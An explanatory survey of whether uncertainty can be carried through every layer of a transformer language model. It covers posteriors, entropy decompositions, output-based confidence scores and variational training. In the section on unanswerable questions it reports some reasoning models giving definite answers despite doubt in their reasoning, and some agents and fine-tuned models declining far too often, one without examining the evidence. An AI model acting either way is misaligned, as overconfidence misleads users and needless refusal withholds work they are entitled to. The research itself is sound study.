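# Carrying uncertainty through the layers of a language model: is a full Bayesian treatment feasible?

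## What would it mean to carry uncertainty through a language model?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design that dates from 2017. Training adjusts the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training text well. Training produces a single value for each weight, although many other sets of values would have fitted the same text about as well. The finished model contains no record of how tightly the data constrained each weight.

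Bayesian statistics can keep that record by replacing the single value of each weight with a probability distribution and computing predictions from the whole distribution. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) traces the use of this idea in neural networks to work by David MacKay and Radford Neal in the 1990s. Applying it to a transformer means tracking the uncertainty through a long chain of operations.

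### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input text to next-token probabilities. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the full computation as pseudocode, and the account here follows its version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments such as "ing", and gives each an ID number. The ID picks out one column of the embedding matrix $W_e$, a large learned table (many programmers store the table the other way round and speak of a row). This column is the token's embedding, a list of $d$ numbers. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position $t$ in the text:

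$$e_t = W_e[:,x_t] + W_p[:,t]$$

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token by multiplying the token's current vector by three learned matrices and adding learned offsets:

$$q_t = W_q e_t + b_q, \qquad k_s = W_k e_s + b_k, \qquad v_s = W_v e_s + b_v$$

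The product of token $t$'s query with token $s$'s key is a score for how relevant $s$ is to $t$. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{attn}}})}{\sum_{u \le t}\exp(q_t^\top k_u/\sqrt{d_{\text{attn}}})}$$

These shares are called attention weights, a confusing name because the model computes them afresh for every text instead of learning them. The head's output for token $t$ is the sum of the values $v_s$, each multiplied by its share $\alpha_{ts}$. Several such heads run in parallel, and one more matrix combines their outputs.

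The layer adds this result to the token's existing vector (a residual addition). A feed-forward part then multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, applies a curved function (GELU in GPT-2), multiplies by a second matrix and again adds the result to the vector. Before each of the two parts, layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset.

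The model normalises the output of the last layer. The unembedding matrix then converts the last token's vector into one raw score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To generate text, the program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again.

In a standard language model, each weight and activation has a single value, so uncertainty can appear only in the final probabilities. Those probabilities don't show whether the model is uncertain because the text could continue in several ways or because it learned too little from its training data.

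### Two kinds of uncertainty

A good model spreads its probability over several colours after "My favourite colour is", because people have different favourites. More training data would not remove this uncertainty, which is called aleatoric. A model may also spread its probability over many years after "The village church was built in", because the village hardly appeared in its training text. This uncertainty is called epistemic. It comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it.

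The line between the two is less firm than the examples suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model class and the information it receives. The next word of a letter may seem random given only the last ten words, but be quite predictable given the whole page.

### The posterior predictive

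Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. A Bayesian treatment starts from a prior, a distribution over weights before any data. Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give the posterior, $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, which says how plausible each setting of the weights is after training. The prediction for an output $y$ given an input $x$ is then

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

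The posterior predictive averages the next-token probabilities from every possible weight setting, counting each setting in proportion to its posterior probability.

Nobody can compute the posterior or the integral exactly for a deep network. Li, Klasson and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, separate the work into choosing a prior, estimating the posterior, and computing predictions from it. For the prediction step, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, name two standard options. One is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws $M$ sets of weights from the approximate posterior, runs the model with each, and averages the results:

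$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

The other is the mean network, a single ordinary pass with every weight set to its posterior mean. It takes little compute but ignores the posterior's spread.

Monte Carlo sampling over the whole model already carries uncertainty through every layer. Each draw changes all the weights together, including the embedding table, the query and key matrices and the feed-forward matrices, so each run has different embeddings, attention weights and logits. After fifty runs, the spread of any internal number estimates its uncertainty, and the same runs also estimate the correlations between numbers. This requires no special mathematics for attention or normalisation. In *Bayesian Layers*, Tran, Dusenberry and colleagues (2018) built software on this principle, in which each draw produces a different function, and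 demonstrated it by fitting a 5-billion-parameter "Bayesian Transformer" for machine translation on 512 cores of Google's TPU chips.

The dispute over feasibility is therefore about how good the posterior is and how much computation it takes. If the posterior is poor, sampling from it gives the wrong uncertainty, even when that uncertainty is propagated faithfully. Gillis and Trappenberg point to studies that obtained a reference posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes a great deal of computation. Those studies found that approximations requiring little computation often differ substantially from the reference.

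*Bayesian Transformer Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2021) describes a Bayesian treatment of all parameters as feasible in theory but very computationally demanding in practice, so its experiments put distributions on only the feed-forward, attention or embedding parameters. Training used one sample at a time. Evaluation used the mean of the uncertain parameters, so the learned spread no longer affected predictions at test time.

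*MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for clinical language models, calls comprehensive yet lightweight end-to-end propagation an open challenge. Given what sampling can already do, the main difficulty is making the propagation lightweight.

### Splitting the total uncertainty

With a posterior in hand, one can try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The usual tool is entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The entropy of the posterior predictive splits exactly into two terms:

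$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I[y;\theta \mid x, \mathcal{D}]}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The expected entropy is the entropy of the prediction under each weight setting, averaged over the settings, and researchers interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information measures how much the predictions differ between settings, which they interpret as epistemic uncertainty.

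A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose there are two candidate next words and two equally plausible weight settings.

| First word's probability under the two settings | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The averaged prediction is 50–50 in every row, so you can't tell the rows apart from the final probabilities alone. In the top row, both settings give each option a 50% probability. In the middle row, each setting puts nearly all the probability on a different option.

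In the bottom row, the settings disagree about which word is likelier, yet the mutual information is close to zero, which is a common complaint about the measure. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this as an underestimate of epistemic uncertainty when predictions are diffuse but distinct, and credit the point to Wimmer, Sale and colleagues. Their paper, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), also questions whether total uncertainty should be a sum of two parts. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adds that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and cites evidence that existing estimators fall to near-random performance once aleatoric uncertainty is more than trivial. This is a concern for language models, because there are normally several good next words.

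The terms in the formula are also only estimates of the quantities people want. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) define irreducible uncertainty as the entropy that would remain after unlimited data. The expected entropy, computed from finite data, estimates that quantity, and mutual information estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove. Both estimates can be poor. They also warn against inferring uncertainty about predictions directly from uncertainty about weights. Different weights can produce the same predictions, so a model can have a wide posterior over its weights and still be confident in its predictions.

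A parallel identity is more convenient for methods that track variances. The total variance of an output equals its average variance within each weight setting plus the variance of its mean across weight settings. This identity should be interpreted in the same way and with the same caution.

### Weights, inputs and activations

Randomness can enter a network in three places, and papers on "uncertainty propagation" do not always mean the same one.

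The posterior represents uncertainty about the weights, while other work represents uncertainty about the input. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) treats the input as random, whether because of noise or deliberate tampering, and passes its mean and covariance through the network layer by layer. This makes good sense for a camera image or a sensor reading.

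Input uncertainty makes much less sense for text, because a token arrives as an exact ID with no measurement error. A token's embedding can be uncertain only because the learned numbers in its column of $W_e$ are uncertain. We would expect more of this uncertainty for rare tokens, because training has had few chances to adjust their columns. This differs from ambiguity about a word's meaning. The word "bank" has the same embedding whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution, and later layers have to determine which is meant. Position vectors can also be uncertain if they are learned, as in GPT-2, but the original transformer computed them exactly from fixed sine and cosine formulas.

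Finally, uncertainty can be carried in the activations, the numbers a network computes along the way. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) replaces the deterministic units of the feed-forward part with random ones and leaves the rest of the transformer unchanged. In experiments on compact next-token models, training stayed stable and repeated runs gave informative measures of uncertainty. Dropout, which randomly zeroes units, is an older example. Noise in an activation is epistemic only if it represents something the data could settle, so that it shrinks as evidence accumulates. Monte Carlo dropout interprets noise this way, treating repeated runs with dropout switched on as approximate draws from a posterior.

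Once a layer's output has a variance, the next layer's arithmetic is much the same wherever that variance came from. Wieczorek and colleagues therefore treat input uncertainty as a special case of their method for uncertain weights.

### What "end-to-end" demands

A full treatment has to satisfy five conditions.

1. The embeddings have a distribution. The vectors entering the first layer must reflect how well training determined each token's column. If a method first introduces uncertainty at the output layer, or halfway up the stack, everything below that point counts as known.

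2. Every layer turns a distribution into a distribution, and this includes the attention scores. Wieczorek and colleagues write such a network as a chain of operators, each of which takes a mean and a variance and returns a new mean and variance. Attention is the hard part. Li and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-2 and an image transformer, fixed the queries and keys at their means and let only the values vary. Their attention weights are therefore single numbers, and any doubt about which earlier token matters is lost.

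3. Correlations survive where they change the answer. Take the residual addition $x + h(x)$. If the two terms were independent, their variances would simply add. But $h(x)$ depends on $x$. Were $h(x)$ equal to $x$, the true variance of the sum would be twice what the independence rule gives; were it equal to $-x$, the true variance would be zero. Tokens are also correlated with each other, because the same uncertain matrices act on all of them. Keeping every correlation is hardly an option, since Wieczorek and colleagues put the increase in memory at a thousand to a hundred thousand times at typical sizes. A method has to choose which ones to keep.

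4. The output averages over the result. The average must be over probabilities, after the softmax. Suppose one weight setting gives the first of two words a lead of 0 in its logit and another gives it a lead of 6. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50 and 0.998, and their average is about 0.75. Averaging the logits first gives a lead of 3 and a probability of 0.95, which is far more confident than the posterior warrants.

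5. The uncertainty is consistent across generated tokens. Suppose a town's name takes two tokens, and that one weight setting gives each of them probability 0.9 while an equally plausible setting gives each 0.1. Averaging over whole sequences gives the name a probability of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Averaging afresh at each token gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as though the model could change its weights halfway through the name. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, set out both versions and note that only the whole-sequence average assumes that all tokens come from the same weights. They add that it is not clear in advance which version predicts better.

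Monte Carlo sampling meets all five conditions if the posterior covers every weight, including the embeddings, and each draw is kept for a whole generated sequence. Methods that need less compute fail to meet one or more of the conditions.

### How experiments judge the result

Meeting these conditions does not make the uncertainty accurate, so researchers also check it against the model's actual errors. Some of their measures concern calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_b$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

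$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so it heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

Good calibration is not enough for selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough. A model that claims 80% confidence on every question and gets 80% of them right has an ECE of zero, and its confidence gives no clue as to which answers to withhold. Measures of ranking fill this gap:

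- Coverage at a fixed risk is the largest share of questions a system can answer, using a confidence threshold, while its error rate stays below a limit such as 1%.
- The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the error rate over all levels of coverage, and lower is better.
- The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case, such as a wrong answer or an unfamiliar kind of input, gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good one; 0.5 is no better than guessing.

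Gillis and Trappenberg recommend using several measures together, because calibration on familiar data poorly predicts behaviour on different kinds of data. They also recommend comparing methods that use the same amount of compute where possible. This matters here because a method that runs a model fifty times should outperform one that runs it once.

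## What do confidence scores taken from the output leave out?

Researchers compute most confidence scores for language models without a posterior, using either the probabilities from one trained network or several answers sampled from it. Carrying uncertainty through every layer takes more computation, so it is worth doing only if it provides something these scores lack.

### Scores from a single answer

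The simplest score is the probability of the chosen token, which suits a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probabilities multiply:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This sequence likelihood falls as the answer gets longer. Two hundred tokens with a probability of 0.99 each give a product of 0.13, so many scores average the tokens' log-probabilities instead.

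Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, tested such scores on nine models of 1 to 9 billion parameters that wrote out their reasoning before answering. On two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, the likelihood of the whole response had an ECE of 50%. A constant confidence of zero would have had the same ECE, because half the answers they tested were right. The AUROC was better, at 0.67 and 0.79, largely because right and wrong responses differed in length.

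The usual remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. Developers choose $T$ on labelled examples, and a value above 1 lowers the confidence. In a yes-or-no classifier whose preferred answer leads by $z$ logits, the confidence becomes

$$c_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

A larger lead gives a higher confidence at every temperature. Leads of 1 and 3 give 0.73 and 0.95 at $T=1$, and 0.62 and 0.82 at $T=2$, so the order of the two answers stays the same. Temperature scaling can therefore improve ECE and NLL in this setting, but it cannot change AUROC or the risk-coverage curve, which depend only on the order. A system that answers only the half of the questions with the highest confidence will answer the same questions before and after scaling.

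With more than two options, changing the temperature can change which of two questions has the higher confidence. Suppose one question has a single serious alternative 1 logit below the top answer, while another has ten alternatives, each 4 logits below. The confidences are 0.73 and 0.85 at $T=1$, but 0.62 and 0.42 at $T=2$. The temperature still only rescales logits from a network with fixed weights, so the best possible temperature is a useful baseline for propagation methods such as GAPA.

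Another approach is to ask for the confidence in words. A typical prompt in *BaseCal* (2026) requests the probability that the guess is correct, without further commentary. The reply is simply more generated text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes a finer version, which uses the model's probabilities $P(d)$ for the first digit after "0.":

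$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

A model split evenly between 6 and 8 gets a confidence of 0.75. A related method asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

### Scores from several answers

Self-consistency samples $K$ answers to the same prompt and uses the share that match the most common answer as the confidence score. Matching is easy for numbers or multiple-choice letters. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so the method needs a way to group answers by meaning.

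Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy for this purpose in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a detector of made-up answers in 2024. A second model checks whether each of two answers entails the other, and the method puts them in one group if so. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives the remaining steps: add up the sequence likelihoods within each group $C_k$, normalise the totals to sum to one, and take the entropy:

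$$\text{SE} = -\sum_k p(C_k \mid x)\log p(C_k \mid x)$$

A simpler version counts the answers with each meaning instead of adding their likelihoods. With ten answers, the semantic entropy is zero if all have the same meaning, and 1.16 bits if seven have one meaning, two have another and one has a third.

When a model answers the same prompt several times, the answers vary because the program picks tokens at random, while the weights stay the same. Monte Carlo sampling from a posterior over the weights would also change the weights between draws.

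### Two models with the same output

The earlier example of two candidate next words shows what these scores leave out. In model A, every posterior sample gives the first word a probability of 0.5. In model B, half the samples give it 0.99 and half give it 0.01. Both models have an average probability of 0.5 and a total entropy of 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0 in model A and about 0.92 bits in model B.

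Any score computed from the averaged next-word probabilities is the same for A and B. Such scores include the maximum probability, the entropy, any temperature-scaled version of these, and the agreement between words sampled from those probabilities.

But more data would affect the two models differently. Suppose a new training example has the same prompt, followed by the first word. Model A's prediction stays at 0.5. In model B, Bayes' rule raises the combined probability of the settings that favour the first word from 0.5 to 0.99, so the prediction for that word becomes 0.98 and the total entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.14 bits.

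Someone with a single trained network is in an even worse position. If training ended in model B's first group of settings, the network gives the first word a probability of 0.99. Ten sampled answers will nearly always agree, and the semantic entropy will be close to zero. Nothing in the output shows that equally plausible settings would have given 0.01.

Good calibration would not reveal the difference, since even a constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks in which the true probability of every outcome is known exactly. They studied predictors that output a distribution over probabilities, and compared those distributions with several independent outcomes for the same input. Repeated outcomes contain the missing information. If the true probability is 0.99 for half the inputs and 0.01 for the rest, two outcomes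 for the same input will agree 98% of the time, compared with 50% if it is 0.5 for every input. But ordinary training text rarely contains two independent continuations of the same passage.

### How well the scores detect errors

The best argument for output-only scores is that they often work well in practice. Token probabilities take almost no extra compute, since the model calculates them anyway. Self-consistency and stated confidence also work on closed models that return only text.

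Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that reason at length before answering: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model (*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*). The 17 tasks covered mathematics, other sciences and humanities. For each question, they averaged the stated confidence over the samples that gave the majority answer, measured self-consistency, and took the mean of the two. The table shows the average AUROC for detecting correct answers.

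| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Two samples with the combined score did better than eight samples with either score alone, which sets a demanding standard for a Bayesian method that needs dozens of runs. The results were uneven, though. On law questions, a single stated confidence reached only 0.57, and eight samples with the combined score reached 0.68.

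How reliable stated confidence is depends heavily on the model. Li, Qiang and colleagues found AUROCs of just 0.55 to 0.58 in their smaller models. Training can help. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reports that a fine-tuning method called CalibSFT raised the AUROC of the digit-based score from 0.84 to 0.88 on familiar kinds of data and cut the ECE of self-consistency from 31% to 18% on unfamiliar kinds.

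How well semantic entropy works depends on the task. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), semantic entropy's AUROC on the programming test LiveCodeBench never exceeded 0.63. One likely reason is that correct programs can look very different, which makes them hard to group.

Wrong answers that a model gives consistently are harder to catch. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods miss them because they measure whether a model's answers agree with each other. *The DECK Taxonomy* sorts wrong answers by whether samples agree and whether token probabilities are high, and finds that each of the four combinations needs a different mix of scores. A posterior would help with consistent errors only where other plausible weight settings give a different answer. If the training data led every plausible setting to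 the same mistake, the mutual information would be low too.

### Several right answers and unclear questions

Many tests of confidence scores use questions with only one right answer. On these questions, a spread of answers usually means that the model lacks knowledge. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested other kinds of questions as well. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set had one right answer. For the second, any of several answers was correct, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third lacked a detail needed to answer it, so the right response was to ask for clarification.

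One study tested 16 confidence scores on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It rated each score by its prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 if the score leads a system to withhold its worst answers first and 0 if the score does no better than chance.

| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
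| Sequence likelihood | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Self-consistency | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 scores got worse in both of the harder settings. If a question has eight equally good answers, a model that knows all of them may give each a probability of one eighth. Its sampled answers will disagree, so likelihood and self-consistency will both be low, as if the model didn't know the answer. Unclear questions caused the opposite error. The models almost never asked for clarification and instead answered consistently under one interpretation, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

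In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) report that current scores fall to nearly random performance on ambiguous data. The effect was milder in the tests by Goloburda and colleagues, where most scores lost between a quarter and a third of their value but remained useful.

### Questions with no answer

A reliable model should also recognise when it cannot answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had false premises, some lacked necessary details, and others had no known answer. The main measure was the share of these questions on which a model declined to give a definite answer.

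Larger models were hardly any better than smaller ones at declining to answer when they should. Training models to reason made them worse at it. Two reasoning models declined 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they came from. Raising one reasoning model's limit from 512 to 4,096 reasoning tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions but did not make it decline more often when it should. The written reasoning often expressed doubt, yet the final answer was definite. The researchers suspect that rewards for correct final answers encourage this behaviour.

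These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same pattern in seven reasoning models from six families. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that higher reasoning settings made OpenAI's GPT 5.4 less likely to decline impossible or unclear instructions for a robot.

The newest models do much better when the test offers a suitable option. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test in which AI agents study satellite images, lets them answer "insufficient evidence" to any question. Ten models chose it in at least 30 of the 36 runs where it was correct. But some also chose it far too often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra declined in 39% of runs on questions about recognising what the images showed, usually without looking at an image.

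Fine-tuning a model to decline more often can have the same drawback. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), one such 3-billion-parameter model answered 23% of answerable questions correctly, compared with 49% for its baseline. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was about the same as before, so the training had mainly made it answer less often without making it much better at choosing which questions to answer.

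### Classifiers trained on hidden states

Some methods use the network's activations but keep its weights fixed. A hidden-state classifier takes the activation vector $h$ at some layer and computes, in its simplest form,

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on answers labelled right or wrong. The result estimates how often answers with similar activations were correct.

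Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, measured how much hidden states add to the information in the output. They trained classifiers to predict errors using features from the meanings of sampled answers, then added token probabilities, and finally added hidden states. On TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.871 to 0.884 and then to 0.908 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 0.882 to 0.894 and then to 0.899 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The sampled answers thus already contained most of the information these classifiers could use. Hidden states helped most with confident mistakes.

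A model's internal states may help more with unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of reasoning models indicate whether a problem is solvable, even when their output does not identify an unsolvable one.

Still, this does not propagate uncertainty through the layers. Each activation vector has one value and no variance, and the classifier's confidence is a separate number that does not affect the layers above. If the network came from one half of model B's posterior, its activations would not show what a network from the other half would have computed. A classifier could learn that certain kinds of answers are often wrong, but only from labelled errors.

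### Scores that use attention

In a long chain of reasoning, most tokens are connecting words that hardly affect the answer. Li, Qiang and colleagues use attention weights to find the few that do. Their method, UQAC, aims to estimate the probability of an answer over all the ways of reasoning towards it:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(\text{answer} \mid r, x)\, p(r \mid x)$$

There are far too many possible reasoning texts $r$ to add up, so the method shortens the problem in four steps:

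1. Starting from the answer tokens, it examines the attention weights on earlier tokens. It reduces the weights of the ten most recent positions and ignores the first token, because models often give these a lot of attention regardless of meaning.
2. It selects the 16 attention heads whose weights have the lowest entropy, combines them, and picks up to three earlier tokens with the most attention. It then repeats the process from those tokens until it reaches the prompt. The tokens found along the way form the "attention chain".
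3. It keeps at most ten tokens from the chain, choosing those whose output logits are most similar to those of the answer.
4. It replaces these tokens one at a time with alternatives that have a probability above 0.01, and adds up the probabilities of the resulting versions, about seven on average.

UQAC's ECE was 34% on GSM8K and 26% on MATH, compared with 49% and 48% for the average probability of the answer tokens. A variant that skips the fourth step did better, at 28% and 22%. Self-consistency with five samples had an ECE of 29% and 16% and ranked answers better, but took much longer to run.

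The method uses attention weights to judge which tokens matter. Each weight is a single number from one forward pass, computed from queries and keys that the method treats as exact. The entropy in the second step also differs from epistemic uncertainty. A head that divides its attention equally between two tokens has high entropy, even if every plausible setting of the model's parameters would produce the same division. Propagating uncertainty would require estimating how much the attention weights vary across those settings.

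### Is the split into two kinds of uncertainty useful?

Researchers disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty even in cases like Model B, which looks like a clear example of it. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) discusses a more extreme version in which only two settings remain plausible, one giving an outcome a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. Measured by mutual information, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum because the two settings make opposite predictions, but under the axioms of Wimmer and colleagues it is close to zero because training has ruled out all but two settings.

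Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so the two estimates contained almost the same information. The distinction is also hard to apply in conversations. The answer to "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" depends on the country. A model cannot learn from further training which country the user means, so the uncertainty seems aleatoric, yet a follow-up question would remove it. They therefore want more research on recognising incomplete questions and asking for the missing details. They accept that the two terms remain useful during training, for example in choosing which examples to label.

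Other researchers ask where the uncertainty comes from. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) points out that it can arise in a model's written reasoning as well as in its final answer. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes measuring a question's ambiguity by its different interpretations instead of its different answers.

There is also evidence that separating the sources of uncertainty helps. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that error predictors using an uncertainty score improved when they also had information about whether a question was ambiguous. They improved with every model, score and dataset in the study. This fits the results of Goloburda and colleagues, whose single scores failed in opposite ways on questions with several answers and on unclear questions.

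The objections are strong reasons not to treat the two estimates as separate, well-defined quantities. They apply less to the narrower question of whether plausible weight settings disagree. In model B, one more example removes most of the uncertainty, whatever we call it.

Measuring that disagreement in a real language model is much harder. The entropy split requires a distribution over the weights, and Liang and colleagues note that large models have an enormous number of weights, which researchers often can't access. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), estimating the mutual information is intractable at this scale, so its experiments use an approximation based on variances.

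## Can a posterior over a language model's weights be obtained?

Every method that carries uncertainty through the layers starts from a distribution over the weights. Researchers cannot compute the exact posterior, so they fit a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$ instead. They have done this for all the weights of language models with up to 773 million parameters. For larger models, they usually fit a distribution only over a small set of weights added during fine-tuning.

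### Variational learning

Ordinary training looks for one setting of the weights with a low loss. Variational learning looks for a distribution whose samples have a low loss on average. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, write the objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\bar{\ell}(\theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

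where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss over the $N$ training examples. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior $p$, and it stops $q$ from shrinking to a single point. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and $\lambda = N$, the best possible $q$ is the exact posterior.

In practice $q$ has to come from a manageable family, nearly always Gaussians with a diagonal covariance. Each weight gets a mean $m_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which doubles the number of learned values, and the method treats the weights as independent. Storing a correlation for every pair of weights is infeasible, since a model with 773 million weights has about $3 \times 10^{17}$ pairs.

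The first large transformer trained this way was the translation model of Tran and colleagues. They started from a design with 2.8 billion parameters and put distributions over the weights in the attention projections and feed-forward layers. Adding standard deviations for these weights raised the parameter count past 5 billion. The model matched the best perplexity of the time (the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better), and its predictions had a higher variance. Tran and colleagues thought the variance might reflect real uncertainty, because the dataset was small for such a big model, but they did not compare the variance with the model's errors.

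In their 2021 work on speech recognition, Xue and colleagues lowered the word error rate by up to 0.5 percentage points. They evaluated the network with its weights set to their means, so the gain came from better means and doesn't show whether the variances were any good.

Progress was slow for several years. Shen and colleagues list explanations that researchers have proposed, including noisy gradients, poor priors and trouble with the "temperature" of the posterior. Wieczorek and colleagues add over-pruning, in which the pull towards the prior effectively switches off much of the network.

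### Learning variances at the cost of ordinary training

Shen and colleagues' answer is an optimiser called Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). It replaces AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, and repeats these steps for each batch of data:

1. Draw a set of weights $\theta$ from the current $q$.
2. Compute the ordinary gradient $\hat g$ of the loss at $\theta$.
3. Estimate the curvature of the loss for each weight as $\hat h = \hat g\,(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$.
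4. Update running averages $g$ and $h$ of the gradient and the curvature, with a correction that keeps $h$ positive.
5. Move the mean: $m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,(g + \delta m)/(h + \delta)$.
6. Set the standard deviation: $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{\lambda (h + \delta)}$.

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\delta$ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and acts as the prior.

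Step 3 estimates the curvature with little extra computation. Near the mean $m$, the gradient for one weight is roughly $a + H(\theta - m)$, where $H$ is the curvature. Multiplying this by $(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$ and averaging over many draws leaves $H$, because $\theta - m$ averages to zero and the term with $a$ vanishes.

Step 6 computes uncertainty from curvature. If the loss rises steeply as a weight moves, the data constrain that weight tightly and $\sigma$ is small. Quadrupling the data while the curvature stays the same halves $\sigma$.

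AdamW also keeps two running averages for each weight, so IVON needs about the same memory. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) reports that drawing the weights adds about 1% to the computation.

Shen and colleagues trained three GPT-2 models from scratch on 49 billion tokens of web text. They used IVON as the sole optimiser, so every trained weight gets a variance.

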